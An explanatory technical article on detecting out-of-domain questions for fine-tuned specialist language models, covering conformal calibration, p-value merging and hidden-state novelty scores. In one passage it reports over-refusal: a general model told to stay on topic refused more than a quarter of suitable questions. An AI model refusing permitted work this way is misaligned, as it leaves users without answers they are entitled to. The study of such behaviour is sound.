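# Out-of-domain detection for specialised language models with conformal prediction and internal features

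## The problem: specialised models answer questions outside their field

Out-of-domain detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside a model's field. It matters most for specialised language models, which developers make by training a general model further on data from one field or task, such as ophthalmology, mental health or school mathematics. Such a specialist usually beats the original general model on questions in its field. It still answers questions outside the field, just as fluently but often badly. A detector flags these questions so that the operator can decline them or send them to a general model.

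### How a specialist comes about

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a base model on a very large, mixed body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of examples with a narrower purpose.

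MentaLLaMA, a mental-health specialist, shows what this involves. Its developers, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentaLLaMA*, started from Llama 2, an open base model from Meta, and adjusted its weights φ to solve

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{(q,r)} \sum_{j=1}^{|r|} \log P_{\phi}(r_j \mid q, r_{<j})$$

Here q is a question, r is the desired reply, and r_j is the j-th token of that reply. For every question-reply pair, training raises the probability of each token in the reply, given the question and the reply tokens before it. The team built about 105,000 pairs from ten existing datasets, mostly Reddit posts with labels for depression, stress, loneliness and similar conditions. Each reply is a label followed by a written justification, and ChatGPT wrote most of the justifications.

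Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023, *MetaMath*) built the MetaMath model the same way, by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 395,000 pairs of mathematics questions and worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the version with 7 billion weights from 14.6% to 66.5%. EYE-LLaMA, an ophthalmology model, was also built from Llama 2. According to Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025, *Polysemantic Dropout*), its developers first continued general training on 766,000 eye-related documents and then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers.

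These models are stacks of layers. Each layer takes one vector of numbers per token and computes a new vector from it and from the vectors of the earlier tokens. This new vector, called the hidden state, contains the layer's activations for that token. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is a single number. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A final linear step turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since the model already computes all its hidden states to answer, a detector can read them with little extra computation.

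### What goes wrong outside the field

The clearest published case concerns MetaMath, a mathematics model. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked it whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. Instead of just answering yes, it stated that 30 states have nuclear plants, divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, took 60% of 50 to get 30 again, and gave 30 as the number of nuclear power plants in the country. It ended with "The answer is: 30", using the wording that ends the solutions in its training data. On a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, the same model reasoned correctly and got the right answer.

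Zhang and colleagues report a second failure, in which the model was asked "Who offered Issac his daughter?" and kept repeating one sentence about the daughter not being Issac's mother. This example is weaker than it looks, because the question comes from a reading-comprehension test and no model could have answered it properly without the passage. Still, the model should have pointed out that the question made little sense on its own, instead of repeating itself.

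Gupta and colleagues observed that MentaLLaMA, a medical model, tied most of its answers to unrelated questions back to mental health, while EYE-LLaMA, another medical model, mostly invented its answers. They describe these tendencies without giving error rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

This behaviour is unsurprising because the training objective rewards replies that resemble the training replies. In one case those are all mental-health labels with justifications, and in the other they are all worked solutions, so neither dataset trains the model to decline a question. The trade-off also appears more widely. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark called BOSS, fine-tuning on a full dataset generally gave the best results on examples like those in the dataset, but models given only a few worked examples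 in the prompt did better on unfamiliar ones.

Instructing a model to stay on topic can work against undisguised off-topic questions, but whether it does depends on the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight general models, not fine-tuned specialists. Each model received a standing instruction describing one job and the topics to accept or refuse, followed by suitable questions and undisguised exam questions on other subjects. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99% of the suitable questions and refused 99% of the off-topic ones. Llama-3.1 (8B) also accepted nearly all the suitable questions, but refused only 25% of the off-topic ones. Mistral (24B) refused almost all the off-topic questions, but also more than a quarter of the suitable ones.

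### In-domain according to what?

An input is in-domain if it is the kind of input the specialised model was trained or deployed to handle, and out-of-domain otherwise. Many papers use the abbreviation OOD, which can stand for "out-of-distribution" or "out-of-domain". In older work, the domain was defined by the training data, which makes sense for a small classifier trained on a single dataset.

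Zhang and colleagues point out that the old definition stops working for a specialised model. The base model's training text covered nuclear power, tax law and most other subjects people write about. If all of it counted as in-domain, hardly any question would be out-of-domain. An outsider also could not draw that boundary in practice. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that the training text of large models is often proprietary, and that even with access, its scale makes it impractical to compute even the average hidden state. A small sample of such varied text can easily give a biased estimate.

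That leaves either the fine-tuning data or the service the operator means to provide as the reference. Gupta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the fine-tuning data. Lei and colleagues use the intended service, since a written policy sets the boundary of the domain in their tests. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) also use the intended service in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, which starts from general models in narrow jobs such as customer support.

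A question can match a model's fine-tuning data but fall outside its stated use. The *EYE-Llama_P Model Card*, which describes a version of the ophthalmology model, gives answering eye-related questions as the intended use and excludes direct diagnosis or treatment without expert supervision. A patient's request for a diagnosis of a red, painful eye is therefore outside the stated use, even though the training documents cover the topic. A score that measures unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag the request, because the words are familiar. Conversely, an eye clinic may want its assistant to handle questions about parking and opening hours, which ophthalmology textbooks do not discuss.

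Even the fine-tuning data don't settle which questions count as out of domain. Gupta and colleagues drew out-of-domain questions for EYE-LLaMA from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance-exam questions in 21 subjects, after removing the ophthalmology questions. *EYE-Llama, an in-domain large language model for ophthalmology*, the paper that presents the model, reports that it scored higher on MedMCQA than Llama 2 and two medical models, Meditron and ChatDoctor. If that lead extends beyond the eye questions, an operator might not want to flag questions from the rest of medicine. Someone has to decide what to flag before building a detector. Where real requests to the service exist, they are a better reference than the fine-tuning data, because false alarms affect the people who send those requests.

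It also matters how far an input is from the in-domain data. A far-domain input differs from that data in both style and subject, while a near-domain input differs only in subject or intent. For EYE-LLaMA, a Reddit post about loneliness is far-domain, and an exam question about the kidney, in the same format as the eye questions it was trained on, is near-domain. Zhang and colleagues built their far-domain tests from pairs of unlike datasets, such as long newsgroup posts and single sentences from film reviews. For near-domain tests, they split one dataset by category. With a set of voice-assistant commands, they held out requests about the weather and restaurant bookings and treated the rest as in-domain.

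Far-domain inputs are easier to catch, partly because texts from distant fields differ in length and layout as well as subject. A detector can score well on a far-domain test by reacting to length alone, so a high score is weak evidence that it would catch the kidney question.

### Wrong answers and harmful requests are separate problems

Hallucination detection tests whether an answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as a response outside the set of correct responses to the prompt. Out-of-domain detection instead checks whether the input is unfamiliar, and in many designs it can do so before the model has written anything. For example, the 7-billion-weight version of MetaMath answers 66.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. The third it gets wrong are all in-domain, so a perfect out-of-domain detector would flag none of them, but it would flag off-topic questions that the model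 happens to answer correctly.

A filter for harmful content sorts questions differently from an out-of-domain detector. Lei and colleagues distinguish generic safety, which concerns whether a model helps people hurt themselves or others, from operational safety, which means accepting and refusing the right questions for a given job. The nuclear-plant question is harmless but off-topic for a mathematics tutor. A post that expresses suicidal thoughts might trigger a harm filter, yet it is a central in-domain case for MentaLLaMA, whose training data includes "suicide" as a label.

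Emde and colleagues work on a problem closer to out-of-domain detection. Their method bounds the probability that a model will produce out-of-domain output, including under adversarial prompting, whereas a detector like the one Gupta and colleagues build checks the incoming question.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a novelty score, which should be higher for out-of-domain inputs. Suppose ten in-domain questions and five out-of-domain questions receive these made-up scores:

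- In-domain: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70
- Out-of-domain: 0.38, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90

The detector flags every input whose score reaches a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-domain inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of out-of-domain inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also raises the false-alarm rate.

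| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.38 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate out-of-domain from in-domain inputs, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random out-of-domain input scores higher than a random in-domain one, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one out-of-domain and one in-domain question. The out-of-domain question at 0.38 scores higher than seven of the in-domain questions, the one at 0.60 scores higher than nine, and the other three score higher than all ten. That makes 46 of 50 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that in-domain inputs tend to score higher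 than out-of-domain ones.

FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-domain inputs. With only five such inputs, the detector must catch all five to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop to 0.38 and FPR@95 is 30%. Despite its AUROC of 0.92, the detector would turn away three in ten legitimate users, which an operator would probably consider too many. On one near-domain test, Zhang and colleagues similarly measured an AUROC of 0.917 and an FPR@95 of 38% for a real detector.

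These definitions treat out-of-domain inputs as the positives, as Gupta and colleagues do. Treating in-domain inputs as the positives would give the same AUROC but generally a different FPR@95, so FPR@95 values are not always comparable across papers.

AUROC results also suggest that unfamiliarity and error are only loosely connected. Liu and colleagues adapted two out-of-domain scores to detect wrong answers and tested them on commonsense questions with a small Llama model. The better score reached an AUROC of about 0.69, against 0.63 for a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own text. Out-of-domain scores therefore carry some information about error, but far too little for one kind of detector to replace the other.

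Every detector of this sort has a score s(x) and a threshold τ, and flags the input x when s(x) ≥ τ. (Some papers reverse the sign and flag low scores.) Gupta and colleagues derive the score from dropout tolerance, the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons whose removal changes the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, the probability the base model gives a text divided by the probability the specialist gives it. AUROC depends only on the score, but the false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold, and choosing the threshold the way FPR@95 does requires a sample of out-of-domain inputs. Operators rarely have a representative sample, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will type. In-domain examples are much easier to collect, so it is more practical to set τ from their scores alone.

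## How conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate

Conformal calibration compares a new input's novelty score with the scores of in-domain examples that the developers kept out of training. The result is a p-value, which is small when few of those examples score as high as the new input. If the operator flags every input whose p-value is at most ε, the false-alarm rate is at most ε on average, for any novelty score and any distribution of in-domain data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that without such a step, most anomaly detectors output a raw score and users pick a threshold by rule of thumb.

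The idea comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999 to put error bounds on any model's predictions. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015) turned it into a detector called inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD) in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*. In their tests on recorded ship tracks, the share of tracks ICAD flagged matched the level they had set. Gupta and colleagues use the same procedure for their two specialised medical models.

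### The procedure

1. Fix a score function s. It can depend on the specialist, its fine-tuning data and anything else the developers have, except the examples used in the next step.
2. Take n in-domain examples that played no part in step 1. This is the calibration set. Compute the examples' scores S₁, …, Sₙ and store them.
3. When a new input x arrives, compute s(x) and then its conformal p-value:

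$$p(x) = \frac{\#\{i \le n : S_i \ge s(x)\} + 1}{n+1}$$

4. Flag x if p(x) ≤ ε.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 examples and 2 of them score higher than the new question, with no ties. Then p = (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03. An operator using ε = 0.05 flags the question, but one using ε = 0.01 does not.

With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, p is at most ε exactly when no more than 4 calibration scores equal or exceed the new one. The detector therefore flags every input that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. Sorting the calibration scores once gives this threshold.

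"Inductive" refers to the fixed score. An earlier version, conformal anomaly detection, defines the score on the whole dataset plus the new input, so every score has to be recomputed whenever an input arrives. This would be impractical for a language model, where a single score can take several runs of the model. ICAD sets aside some data for calibration and scores those examples only once.

### Why the bound holds

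The proof assumes only that the n calibration inputs and a new in-domain input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what is left for the next. The simplest way to satisfy the assumption for a specialised model is to draw the calibration examples at random from its users' real questions.

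With the new input's score, Sₙ₊₁, there are n + 1 scores in all. The numerator of the p-value is R, the number of these scores that are at least as high as Sₙ₊₁. R includes Sₙ₊₁ itself, which is why the numerator has an added 1.

If no two scores are equal, R is simply the new score's rank from the top. Each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, equally likely to have the second highest, and so on down the list. R therefore takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). Writing k for ε(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number,

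$$P(p \le \varepsilon) = P(R \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

The argument is slightly different when scores are tied. Let each input's count be the number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as its own, and suppose that m inputs have a count of k or less. The lowest-scoring of these has a count of at least m, because all m scores are at least as high as its own. Its count is also at most k, so m is at most k. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that it is one of those m is at most k/(n + 1).

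Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the corresponding result for predictions "almost obvious". The argument does not depend on how s works or on the shape of the data, and n can be small. The bound therefore holds even for a model that nobody can analyse directly.

The assumption can fail in several ways. One is calibrating on examples the specialist was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning makes those texts more familiar to the model than new questions on the same subject, so a score that measures unfamiliarity will tend to be too low for them. The threshold is then too low, and ordinary in-domain questions set off more alarms than ε allows. Choosing the layer that looks best on the calibration set causes a similar problem, because the choice of score then depends on the calibration examples but not on the new input. Developers need separate data for that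 choice. The assumption can also fail later if users' questions drift away from those in the calibration set.

### The same result as a coverage guarantee

Most of the conformal literature is about predicting labels, and states the result differently. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a model has to predict an unknown label y for an input x. The method returns a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Statisticians call that probability coverage.

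An out-of-domain detector has no label to predict, but the theorem carries over. Vovk restates his own result for whole examples, without separating input from label. For the detector, let q be the calibration score in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The accepted region is

$$A = \{x : s(x) \le q\}$$

and a new in-domain input falls inside it with probability at least 1 − ε. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, q is the 95th-lowest score, which is also the fifth highest, so this is the same test as before. The false-alarm bound and the coverage guarantee are two ways of writing one fact.

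The guarantee requires only that the region A contain nearly all in-domain inputs, so A may also contain nearly all out-of-domain inputs.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies only to the false-alarm rate, not to the detection rate. A score that ignores the question and returns a random number still satisfies the theorem. Calibrated at ε = 0.05, it flags 5% of in-domain questions and 5% of out-of-domain ones. A score that runs backwards, giving out-of-domain questions the lowest values, also satisfies the theorem, though it would flag 5% of in-domain questions and none of the out-of-domain ones.

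How well the detector catches out-of-domain inputs therefore depends on the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing the score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction. AUROC is an imperfect guide to that choice because it averages over all thresholds, while an operator uses just one, usually with a low false-alarm rate. In Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), *Beyond Validity*, simulated detectors with the same AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found. They tested inputs in large batches and limited the share of false alarms among everything flagged, which is stricter than a single test at 5%. But in both settings, detection depends on how many anomalies score above almost all of the normal examples.

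A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of in-domain questions would look at least as unusual as this one. It does not mean that the question has a 3% chance of being in-domain. That chance also depends on how often people send out-of-domain questions, and the calibration set contains no information about that.

A less obvious limitation is that ε bounds only the average false-alarm rate over all in-domain inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains that, for prediction intervals, the standard theorem bounds the mean coverage across inputs but not the coverage at any one input. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women.

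EYE-LLaMA, the ophthalmology specialist, could easily run into this problem. Gupta and colleagues report that its fine-tuning data contain about 18,000 question-answer pairs from medical datasets, 15,000 generated by GPT-3.5 and 1,500 from medical forums. The forum questions are probably the closest of the three to what a patient would type, but they make up only 4.3% of the total. If the calibration set had the same mix, a detector could flag every forum question and nothing else, and its false-alarm rate would still be under 5%.

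Vovk's remedy is to sort the examples into categories and compute each p-value using only calibration examples from the new input's category. The bound then holds within every category. For a detector, the operator must be able to work out the category from the input itself, such as from the question's source or length. Each category also needs its own calibration set, but a random sample of 99 pairs from EYE-LLaMA's data would include only about four forum questions.

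### Small calibration sets and ties

Four calibration examples are too few to flag any question at ε = 0.05, because p cannot fall below 0.20. The new input is included in the count used to compute p, so even when it scores higher than all n calibration examples, p = 1/(n + 1).

A conformal detector needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples to flag anything at level ε, which is 19 for ε = 0.05, 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001.

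The ten in-domain scores used earlier to illustrate AUROC show the effect. With these scores as the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.091, so at ε = 0.05 the detector flags nothing, not even the out-of-domain question that scored 0.90. At ε = 0.10 it flags any question that scores above 0.70, which catches three of the five out-of-domain questions. At ε = 0.20 the threshold drops to 0.55 and the detector catches four.

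Leaving out the added 1 would make the detector look more sensitive. The question at 0.90 would have a p-value of 0/10 = 0, below any ε. But a new in-domain question has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten calibration questions, so a detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of 9.1%.

Counting ties raises the p-value, which makes a false alarm less likely. If 2 of 99 calibration scores are higher than the new one and another 6 are equal to it, all 8 count, so p is 0.09 instead of 0.03 and the operator doesn't flag the question at ε = 0.05. Hennhöfer and Preisach explain that the p-value is uniform on the grid 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 when there are no ties, and that small p-values can be rarer still when there are. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 that Gupta and colleagues describe is therefore only an approximation. The bound on the false-alarm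 rate holds with or without ties.

Tied scores can leave part of the false-alarm allowance unused, which reduces detection. Gupta and colleagues switch neurons off a fixed number at a time, so their score, dropout tolerance, can take only certain values and is prone to ties. An operator can break ties at random to use the full allowance, but the detector might then flag a question once and accept the identical question later.

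### How far a single calibration set can miss

The probability in the theorem is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. An operator draws one calibration set and then uses it for months. Some sets contain unusually few high scores, which makes the threshold too low for as long as the operator keeps it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the ordinary guarantee as one that holds on average across researchers with different datasets, which may not satisfy an individual researcher.

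The size of the problem can be worked out exactly if the scores are continuous, meaning that ties have probability zero. For any threshold, there is some true share of in-domain inputs that score above it. Replace each calibration score by that share. The 99 resulting numbers are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, assuming the calibration examples are independent draws. The threshold at ε = 0.05 is the fifth-highest score, so the detector's true false-alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of 99 uniform random numbers. Such a quantity follows a Beta distribution. In general, with k equal to ε(n + 1) rounded down,

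$$\text{true false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

When ε(n + 1) is a whole number, the mean is exactly ε and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n+2}}$$

At ε = 0.05, the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate across calibration sets is about 0.022 with 99 calibration examples and 0.007 with 999. With 99 examples, about one calibration set in six gives a true false-alarm rate above 7%, and about one in twenty gives a rate above 9%. With 999, fewer than one set in a hundred gives a rate above 7%.

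Lower values of ε need more calibration data, because the spread of the true false-alarm rate relative to ε shrinks roughly as 1/√(nε), where nε is the number of calibration examples expected above the threshold. Bates and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.01, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 examples.

An operator who wants assurance about the calibration set actually in use can run the test at a stricter level. Vovk shows that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a target E only if fewer than k of the n calibration examples fall in the top share E of the in-domain distribution, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. To keep the true rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets, the operator must run the test at 0.02 with 99 examples, or at 0.041 with 999. With 99 examples, the operator therefore gives up more than half of the permitted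 false alarms, along with the detections that would have come with them.

This adjustment works for one level chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every level at once, again for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a share of 90%, one version of their method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

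Calibration examples come out of the data available for training, which can be a problem for small datasets. *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) explains that holding out too few examples makes the calibration unreliable, while holding out too many weakens the predictions by leaving too little training data. Its experiments used two training examples for every calibration example. The trade-off is rarely this difficult for a specialist language model. MentaLLaMA had about 105,000 training pairs, so holding back 999 of them would have taken less than 1%. There is little reason to calibrate a model like that on 99 examples, unless each one takes substantial resources to score or has to be collected from real users.

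### Merging p-values from several scores

A detector can compute more than one score for the same question. Gupta and colleagues compute one in each of three layers because they reason that a question is at a different stage of processing in each. A single score can also fail to reflect some differences between inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* reports that earlier statistics could give similar values to two very different sequences, and introduces two new scores.

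Each score yields its own valid p-value, but the operator needs one decision. Flagging the question if any of three p-values is at most ε could triple the false-alarm rate. Flagging it if their average is at most ε can also push the rate above ε, as an example with two p-values shows. Let the first, p₁, be uniform between 0 and 1. Let the second be 2ε − p₁ when p₁ is at most 2ε, and equal to p₁ otherwise. The second p-value is then uniform as well, so each is valid alone. Their average is exactly ε whenever p₁ ≤ 2ε, which happens with probability 2ε. At ε = 0.05, this detector would raise false alarms 10% of the time.

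Doubling the average repairs it. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, collect rules of this kind, each of which multiplies some average of K p-values by a factor large enough to make the result valid under any dependence between them:

- The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K. The result is at most ε only if some p-value is at most ε/K, and the K chances of that add up to no more than ε.
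- The arithmetic mean needs a factor of 2, and no smaller factor works in general.
- The geometric mean is valid with a factor of e, about 2.72. The exact factor is slightly lower for small K, about 2.52 for three p-values.
- The harmonic mean, K divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is valid with a factor of e ln K for K above 2. The exact factor is again lower.

They also cite an older result by Rüger, in which the k-th smallest p-value is valid after multiplication by K/k. Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20 for one question. The rules then produce quite different answers:

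| Rule | Calculation | Merged p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3 × 0.01 | 0.030 |
| Rüger, second smallest | 1.5 × 0.04 | 0.060 |
| Harmonic mean, exact factor | 2.75 × 0.0231 | 0.063 |
| Harmonic mean, factor e ln 3 | 2.99 × 0.0231 | 0.069 |
| Geometric mean, factor e | 2.72 × 0.0431 | 0.117 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 × 0.0833 | 0.167 |

Only Bonferroni flags the question at ε = 0.05, because it depends entirely on the one layer that reacted strongly. If all three layers had given 0.02, Bonferroni would return 0.06 and the arithmetic mean 0.04, so the arithmetic mean would flag the question but Bonferroni would not. The operator has to pick a rule before seeing the p-values, because computing all of them and keeping the smallest result could raise the false-alarm rate above ε.

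Gupta and colleagues also use the harmonic mean, but with a factor of ln K, which they list among the valid ones. This is a mistake for three layers. Vovk and Wang give ln K as an asymptotic formula, meaning that the ratio of the exact factor to ln K approaches 1 as K grows, and they note that the formula is not valid for finite K. The ratio converges slowly and is still 1.5 at K = 400. At K = 3, the exact factor is about 2.75, whereas ln 3 is 1.10.

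In the example above, a factor of ln 3 gives a merged p-value of 0.025, so at ε = 0.05 the detector would flag a question that the valid harmonic rule would not. Under the worst possible dependence between the p-values, the false-alarm rate at that level could reach about 12.5%. Three layers of one model are unlikely to produce this worst case. If they always gave identical p-values, for instance, the plain harmonic mean would need no factor. Still, a detector with the ln K factor is not proven to keep its false-alarm rate at or below ε, so its developers can only measure the rate and hope that the dependence stays the same.

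Majority voting flags a question when most layers flag it. Its false-alarm rate can be bounded, although Gupta and colleagues, who include it as a comparison, state that it has no guarantee. With three layers, a majority flags the question exactly when the second-smallest p-value is at most ε. By Rüger's result, the probability of that for an in-domain question is at most 1.5ε. Running each layer at ε = 0.033 instead of 0.05 would therefore keep the vote's false-alarm rate below 5%.

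The valid rule that detects the most depends on how closely the scores are related. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, Bonferroni did very well when the tests were nearly independent, and the arithmetic mean did well when they were closely related. The geometric mean did well in most settings, and the harmonic mean nearly always did poorly. Scores from layers that process the same question are closely related, which favours the arithmetic or geometric mean. But the simulations used simple tests on normally distributed data, so their results are only a starting point for language models.

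All of these rules lose power because they must hold under every possible dependence between the p-values. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the geometric mean leads to Fisher's method if the p-values are independent. Fisher's method would combine 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20 into about 0.004, whereas the geometric mean with its factor of e gives 0.117. An operator can't claim independence for three layers of the same model, but the gap shows how much evidence the correction can discard.

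### Combining the scores before calibration

The developers can avoid the factors by merging the three layer scores into one, for example by putting them on a common scale and averaging them, and then calibrating the combined score once. The rank argument works for any score function, including one that combines several numbers, so ranking the new question's combined score among those of the calibration examples gives a valid p-value with no correction.

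The only requirement is that the recipe treats the calibration examples and the new input alike. A common scale taken from training data meets this requirement automatically. Developers who would rather combine ranks, which avoids choosing a scale, should pool the new input with the calibration examples, rank all n + 1 inputs within each layer, average each input's ranks over the layers, and rank the averages.

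Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, use this kind of second ranking for a different purpose. They want to compare an input mainly with calibration examples that resemble it, but the natural weighted p-value isn't valid in finite samples. So they treat the weighted p-value as a new score, compute it for the calibration examples too, and rank the input's score among theirs. The final p-value is valid because their method of computing the scores doesn't depend on the order of the pooled examples.

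In the three-layer example, the new question has an average p-value of 0.083. If the same inputs nearly always look unusual at every layer, roughly 8% of in-domain questions will have an average that low, and the final p-value will be about 0.08. If the layers' p-values are independent, only about 0.3% will, and with 99 calibration examples the final p-value will usually be 0.01, the smallest possible. Doubling the arithmetic mean gives 0.167 in both cases. The second ranking gives smaller p-values because it uses the dependence between layers found in the calibration examples instead of allowing for the worst case.

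Merging p-values still makes sense when no common calibration set exists, for instance when two suppliers each provide a calibrated detector and keep their data private. But Gupta and colleagues' method already computes all three layer scores for the same calibration questions, so they could have combined the scores first and kept the bound at ε without a multiplying factor. They could also have weighted the layers by how well they detect, as long as the weights came from separate data.

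## Novelty scores computed from hidden states

Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate for any novelty score, but the share of off-topic questions a detector catches depends on the score. Many published scores use the model's hidden states. Developers collect the hidden-state vectors for in-domain examples, describe the region they occupy, and measure how far a new input's vector falls outside it. This requires no out-of-domain examples.

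### From many token vectors to one

A question of 30 tokens produces 30 hidden states in every layer, but most scores need a single vector. One option is the last token's hidden state, the only one that depends on every token in the question. The other common option is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states h₁, …, h_T of all T tokens:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Novelty scores can use hidden states from only the last token or from every token, and neither option is always better. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares them on a pretrained Gemma model and on a guard model, which is fine-tuned to separate safe from unsafe text. The guard model's last token worked best, probably because guard training usually attaches the classifier to that token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in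 Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well simple classifiers trained on hidden states recognise high-stakes conversations from an unfamiliar source. Classifiers that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with about 0.69 for those that used only the last token.

Last-token scores work less well on long inputs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studies a filter that compares a prompt's last-token states with those of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. When all the examples were short, the AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. Hidden states shift as a text gets longer, and a single vector may retain little trace of one harmful sentence in a long document. Comparing long prompts with longer examples raised the AUROC to 0.72, and it rose to 0.83 when the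 filter also used the hidden state at every 256th token.

The shift with length also matters for a detector that has only in-domain examples. If long questions are rare in the calibration set, they could account for most of the false alarms unless the operator calibrates for them separately.

### Mahalanobis distance

Once each example is a single vector z, the detector needs a measure of how unusual a new vector is. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the in-domain mean, rescaled so that a deviation counts for less in directions where in-domain vectors vary a lot. If μ is the mean of the in-domain vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the squared distance is

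$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

When the numbers are uncorrelated, this is just the sum of each squared deviation divided by its variance.

Some in-domain data come with class labels. The detector can then compute the distance to the mean m_c of each class c, using the covariance matrix W within classes, and keep the smallest:

$$S_{\text{labels}}(z) = \min_{c}\;(z-m_c)^{\top}\,W^{-1}\,(z-m_c)$$

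An invented eye-clinic model has vectors that contain only two numbers. Half of its in-domain questions are about symptoms, and their vectors cluster around (−4, 0). The other half are about treatment, and their vectors cluster around (4, 0). Within each cluster, the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Across all the questions, the mean is (0, 0), the first number has variance 1 + 16 = 17, and the second has variance 1.

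| New vector | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance, no labels | Squared Mahalanobis distance, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 36/17 ≈ 2.1 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The vector (0, 3) is closer to the mean than (6, 0) in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because in-domain questions hardly vary in the second coordinate. Without labels, the vector (0, 0) gets the lowest possible novelty score even though almost no in-domain question lies near it. The version with labels avoids this error because (0, 0) is far from both clusters.

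Mahalanobis distance also requires a good estimate of Σ. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions, and its inverse is unreliable if there are only slightly more. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses this problem for chatbots with only a few examples per intent. It uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one.

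### Neighbours, subspaces and boundaries

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the in-domain region. The detector stores the in-domain vectors and scores a new vector by its distance to the k-th closest of them:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

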